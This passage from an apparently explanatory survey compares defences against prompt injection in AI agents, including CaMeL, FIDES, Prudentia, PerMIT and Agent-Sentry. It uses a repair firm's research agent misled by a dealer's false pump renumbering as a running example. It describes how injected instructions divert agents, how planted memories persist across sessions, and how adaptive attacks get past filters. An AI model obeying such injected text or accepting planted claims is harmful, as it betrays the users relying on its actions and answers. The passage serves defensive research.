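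The zero in the attack column is the count after Costa and colleagues checked the results by hand. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, which they removed. Across the agents they tested, their reasons for removing cases included that an attack altered only the text of an answer, without changing the agent's actions or leaking data. Such attacks matter for a research agent, because the text of the answer is all it produces. The researchers also labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, and a real company has no such list of attacks to work from.

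*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks on AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that, on the same benchmark, CaMeL was much more secure than tool filtering and two prompt-based defences, with a modest drop in completed tasks. But Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues say in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that designs of this kind can reduce task completion by up to 30%.

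Both designs also need more computation. Kolluri and colleagues say such defences use more tokens than filters and prompts do. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) report in *Agent-Sentry* that CaMeL's developers acknowledge substantial overhead from repeatedly calling models and generating code.

### Where the plan needs the page

A plan fixed before reading is close to a scripted chain, except that a model writes a new script for each question. It restores part of fixed-order delivery, because the planner settles the order of requests before anyone's page can influence it. In the pump case, this makes no difference as long as each step needs only a value from the one before. The trouble starts when a page's content determines what the next request should be:

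| What the agent finds | What the next request depends on | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract | The pump's name | Passes it on in a variable | Reads it, or passes it on in a variable |
| One catalogue entry | The part number | Passes it on in a variable | Passes it on in a variable |
| **Two pumps under one name** | How the two differ | Fails, unless the program has a branch for this | Asks the quarantined model to choose, or reads the page |
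| **A register page that directs readers to an archive** | The direction itself | Misses the archive, unless the program includes it | Follows the direction if the firm trusts the register |
| **The dealer's claim of a new number** | Whether to search again, and for what | Searches again only if the program includes a check for new numbers | Can search again after a yes-or-no answer |

If FIDES reads the catalogue page to tell the two pumps apart, it can keep researching, but it can no longer order a replacement pump without approval. It may also be unable to search outside sites for details from the private contract. This seems a reasonable compromise for a firm that mainly wants an answer.

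AgentDojo contains few cases like the last three rows. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require an agent to change its plan along the way. Costa and colleagues' percentages imply about 20, because they include any task in which the planner has to see a result. By either count, a defence can score well on most of the benchmark without changing its first plan.

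Li and colleagues therefore wrote 60 tasks that all require replanning. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo, and each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. CaMeL completed none of them, according to Sequeira and Iqbal. This result was almost guaranteed because the tasks require what CaMeL forbids, so it is weak evidence of how often CaMeL would fail in ordinary use. Agents using either of two filters that look for injected instructions also completed almost none of the tasks, because the filters couldn't tell the helpful instructions from the malicious ones.

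A fixed plan harms open-ended research the most, because each step can depend on a newly found fact. A payment task may need only one unexpected fact from a web page.

### Asking a person at the right moment

Kolluri and colleagues try to recover some flexibility with Prudentia, a planner built on FIDES. The FIDES planner isn't given the policies, so it may open a variable needlessly and then have its next action blocked. Prudentia is given the labels and the policies, and must explain why it needs to open a variable before doing so.

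It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text, which then counts as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

Kolluri and colleagues also object to the usual way of measuring the cost of these designs. Earlier tests compared a protected agent that could never ask for approval with an unprotected one that never had to. Real products often ask before every consequential action. They therefore measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals:

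TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) / (all tasks)

With o3-mini on AgentDojo, they found:

| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Approvals over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

The protected agents do better on this measure. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES when approvals were unlimited (73.2% against 75.7%), but it needed about half as many approvals (19.2 against 36.8).

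In their comparison, Kolluri and colleagues assume that a careful user approves good actions and stops bad ones. They acknowledge that people who see too many requests start approving them without thinking. Fewer requests might make people more careful, but the study didn't test real users.

The second benchmark, WASP, has agents use simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit that contain injected instructions. The instructions diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and the model. They never diverted Prudentia, which completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with all four models and needed no approvals. But the user only asked the agent to comment on a post or upvote it, which it can do without reading anything a stranger wrote, so WASP tests hiding text only when the agent doesn't need that text.

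In the pump case, Prudentia could ask the firm to endorse the catalogue page that lists two pumps, and also the dealer's page. If an employee endorsed the dealer's page, the false renumbering would count as trusted, and the planner could act on it without asking again.

### A quarantined reader for memory

An agent with a memory can carry a false claim from one task to another. If it stored "CP-2207 is now CP-2290" in March, it might search for the wrong number in October without visiting the dealer's page again. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) applies the dual-model idea to this problem.

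In PerMIT, a quarantined reader searches the stored material and returns an opaque handle, a reference that the planner can use but not read. Before the planner can read any of the text itself, a person or another model must accept or reject it at a confirmation gate, which shows the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction. If the text is accepted, the planner can read it and change its plan.

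Jiang and colleagues prove two guarantees and checked the proofs by computer for a single user. Under the first, every input to a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value that the user accepted for that tool. The second concerns the agent's reasoning. Take two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same user input and the same starting state, but with different untrusted material in memory. If DT is everything the gate displays, together with the decisions made there, and Beh is everything the planner does, then

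DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

So a planted memory can affect the agent only through text that someone is shown at the gate.

The guarantee depends on the decision at the gate. Jiang and colleagues state that trust here "denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness". Accepting a value also covers any later use of it with the same tool. Once an employee accepts "CP-2290" for the register, the agent can search the register for it again next year on another job.

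When a model did the checking, no attack succeeded against PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark that plants text in one session and activates it in a later one. Jiang and colleagues also let users share memories. Once enough users have accepted a memory for a given tool, new users can use it without confirming it. In a test with up to 90 agents and no people, no planted instruction gained enough acceptances to skip confirmation, and the shared memories helped new agents with customer-service tasks. Plausible errors are a harder test. If 20 repair firms all accepted the dealer's page, their acceptances would be another case of false corroboration.

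### Learning what an agent normally does

Agent-Sentry leaves the agent free to read and plan as it likes, and checks only its actions. Sequeira and Iqbal first record an agent's ordinary runs, including where each tool's inputs came from. A new action then goes through up to three checks:

1. A classifier trained on the earlier runs allows the action, blocks it or marks it as unclear.
2. For an unclear action, software allows it if its sensitive inputs are known values from trusted sources.
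3. If that doesn't settle the matter, a language model compares the action with the user's request.

On AgentDojo and AgentDyn combined, this blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. It allows far more ordinary work than a fixed plan does on AgentDyn, but it gives up any guarantee that injections will be blocked. It also relies on the agent to report where its inputs came from, and its third check uses a model that may read some untrusted text.

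Sequeira and Iqbal designed the method for agents with narrow, repetitive jobs, and it suits them. A research agent does something new on most days, so its past runs are a weaker guide. More importantly for the repair firm, the checks apply to actions that change something, such as sending an email, but not to searches. Agent-Sentry would therefore let the agent read the dealer's page, search the register for CP-2290 and report that the pump is fine.

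### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Tests with a fixed set of injections can make a defence look stronger than it is. A filter may learn to catch the wording in the benchmark, but an attacker can use different wording. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, tested published defences against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to beat it.

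Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoDojo* that the attacks raised the success rate against many of the defences to above 90%. Kolluri and colleagues report that a combination of two methods for training models to ignore instructions in data failed every time, and that about a dozen other defences were about as easy to defeat. All of these defences relied on the model or a filter to recognise an attack, and none restricted what the agent could do.

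One objection to this kind of test is that few real attackers have so much help. Nasr and colleagues' attackers could see inside the model and had a lot of computing power, and Ma and colleagues note that people often helped to write the attacks, which makes the results hard to repeat. Ma and colleagues therefore built an automatic test that needs less computing power. Their attacker doesn't know which defence the agent uses and sees only whether each attempt works, and a language model uses that result to revise the injection a few times.

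Even this weaker attacker could often get past a defence. PIGuard, a filter built to detect injections, stopped all the fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the adapted ones succeeded 28.0% of the time. With that model, five of the ten defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, and adapting the attacks raised it for four of them. The exception was Progent, which enforces written rules about which tools the agent may call and with what inputs.

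Developers of information-flow designs take such results as support for their approach, and Kolluri and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues' findings as the reason to prefer checks that don't depend on a model's judgment. The argument has merit, because rewording an injection doesn't change a label or a policy. But Progent, the design that held up best in this comparison, lost much of its usefulness in Li and colleagues' tests, where accurate rules were hard to write for a larger set of tools. Most of the ten defences in AutoDojo gave up either security or a good deal of usefulness.

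Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed much more often when the user leaves the choice of action to the content, as in "do whatever the email asks", than when the user names the action, even if the agent has to look up the details. A vague request gives a defence little to compare the agent's behaviour with. Open-ended research requests are usually vague about method, so they may have the same weakness, although the benchmark didn't include them.

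Few studies have tested research agents' defences adaptively, with attacks designed specifically to beat them. Luo and colleagues found 14 studies that evaluated a defence for search and research agents, and almost none of them used such attacks.

### A false fact in a correct plan

Suppose CaMeL works perfectly. The planner writes a sensible program that includes a check for new part numbers. The quarantined reader finds the dealer's page and returns CP-2290. The interpreter makes exactly the calls in the program, no private data leaks, and the agent tells the firm that there is no recall.

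Qu and colleagues' paper of May 2026 has a useful way to describe what went wrong. They divide the security of an agent into four properties:

- Instruction integrity means that every action traces back to an instruction from the user.
- Data flow integrity means that data goes only where its origin permits.
- Tool integrity means that each tool does what it claims and nothing else.
- Judgment integrity means that irrelevant or manipulative content doesn't distort the agent's conclusions.

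They judge that CaMeL fully enforces the first two and does nothing for the other two. None of the 11 defences they reviewed fully enforces judgment integrity, and the ones that help do so by detecting or removing suspicious text.

Software can inspect the parts of a tool call, for example by comparing an email address with a list or tracing a number to the file it came from. A judgment about which pump is safer has no parts that can be checked this way, and the agent has to read the untrusted pages to make it. Having a quarantined model read the pages doesn't solve the problem, because that model then makes the judgment. Costa and colleagues concede that an email could trick their quarantined model into writing an empty summary, which the planner would then send to the right person.

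The newer designs have the same limit. Sequeira and Iqbal exclude attacks that change only the agent's answer, such as a wrong summary or a dangerous link. The guarantees of Kolluri and colleagues' design, like those of FIDES and CaMeL, depend on the tools being honest, so they also don't cover the dealer's false recall lookup.

Other defences try to keep the agent from accepting false claims, but they are less reliable. RobustRAG can guarantee an answer for a single search when most of the passages are uncorrupted. Query anchoring, verification prompting and provenance tagging each reduced some attacks on research agents but not others. A developer could combine one of these defences with an information-flow design to make the agent less likely to accept a false claim and to limit the damage if it does.

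Labels can also help with facts when someone knows in advance which source should settle a question. For example, a rule might accept new part numbers only from the manufacturer. Such a rule would not have helped with the criterion an attacker invented for comparing power stations, because no one could have named the right source for a measure that didn't exist yet.
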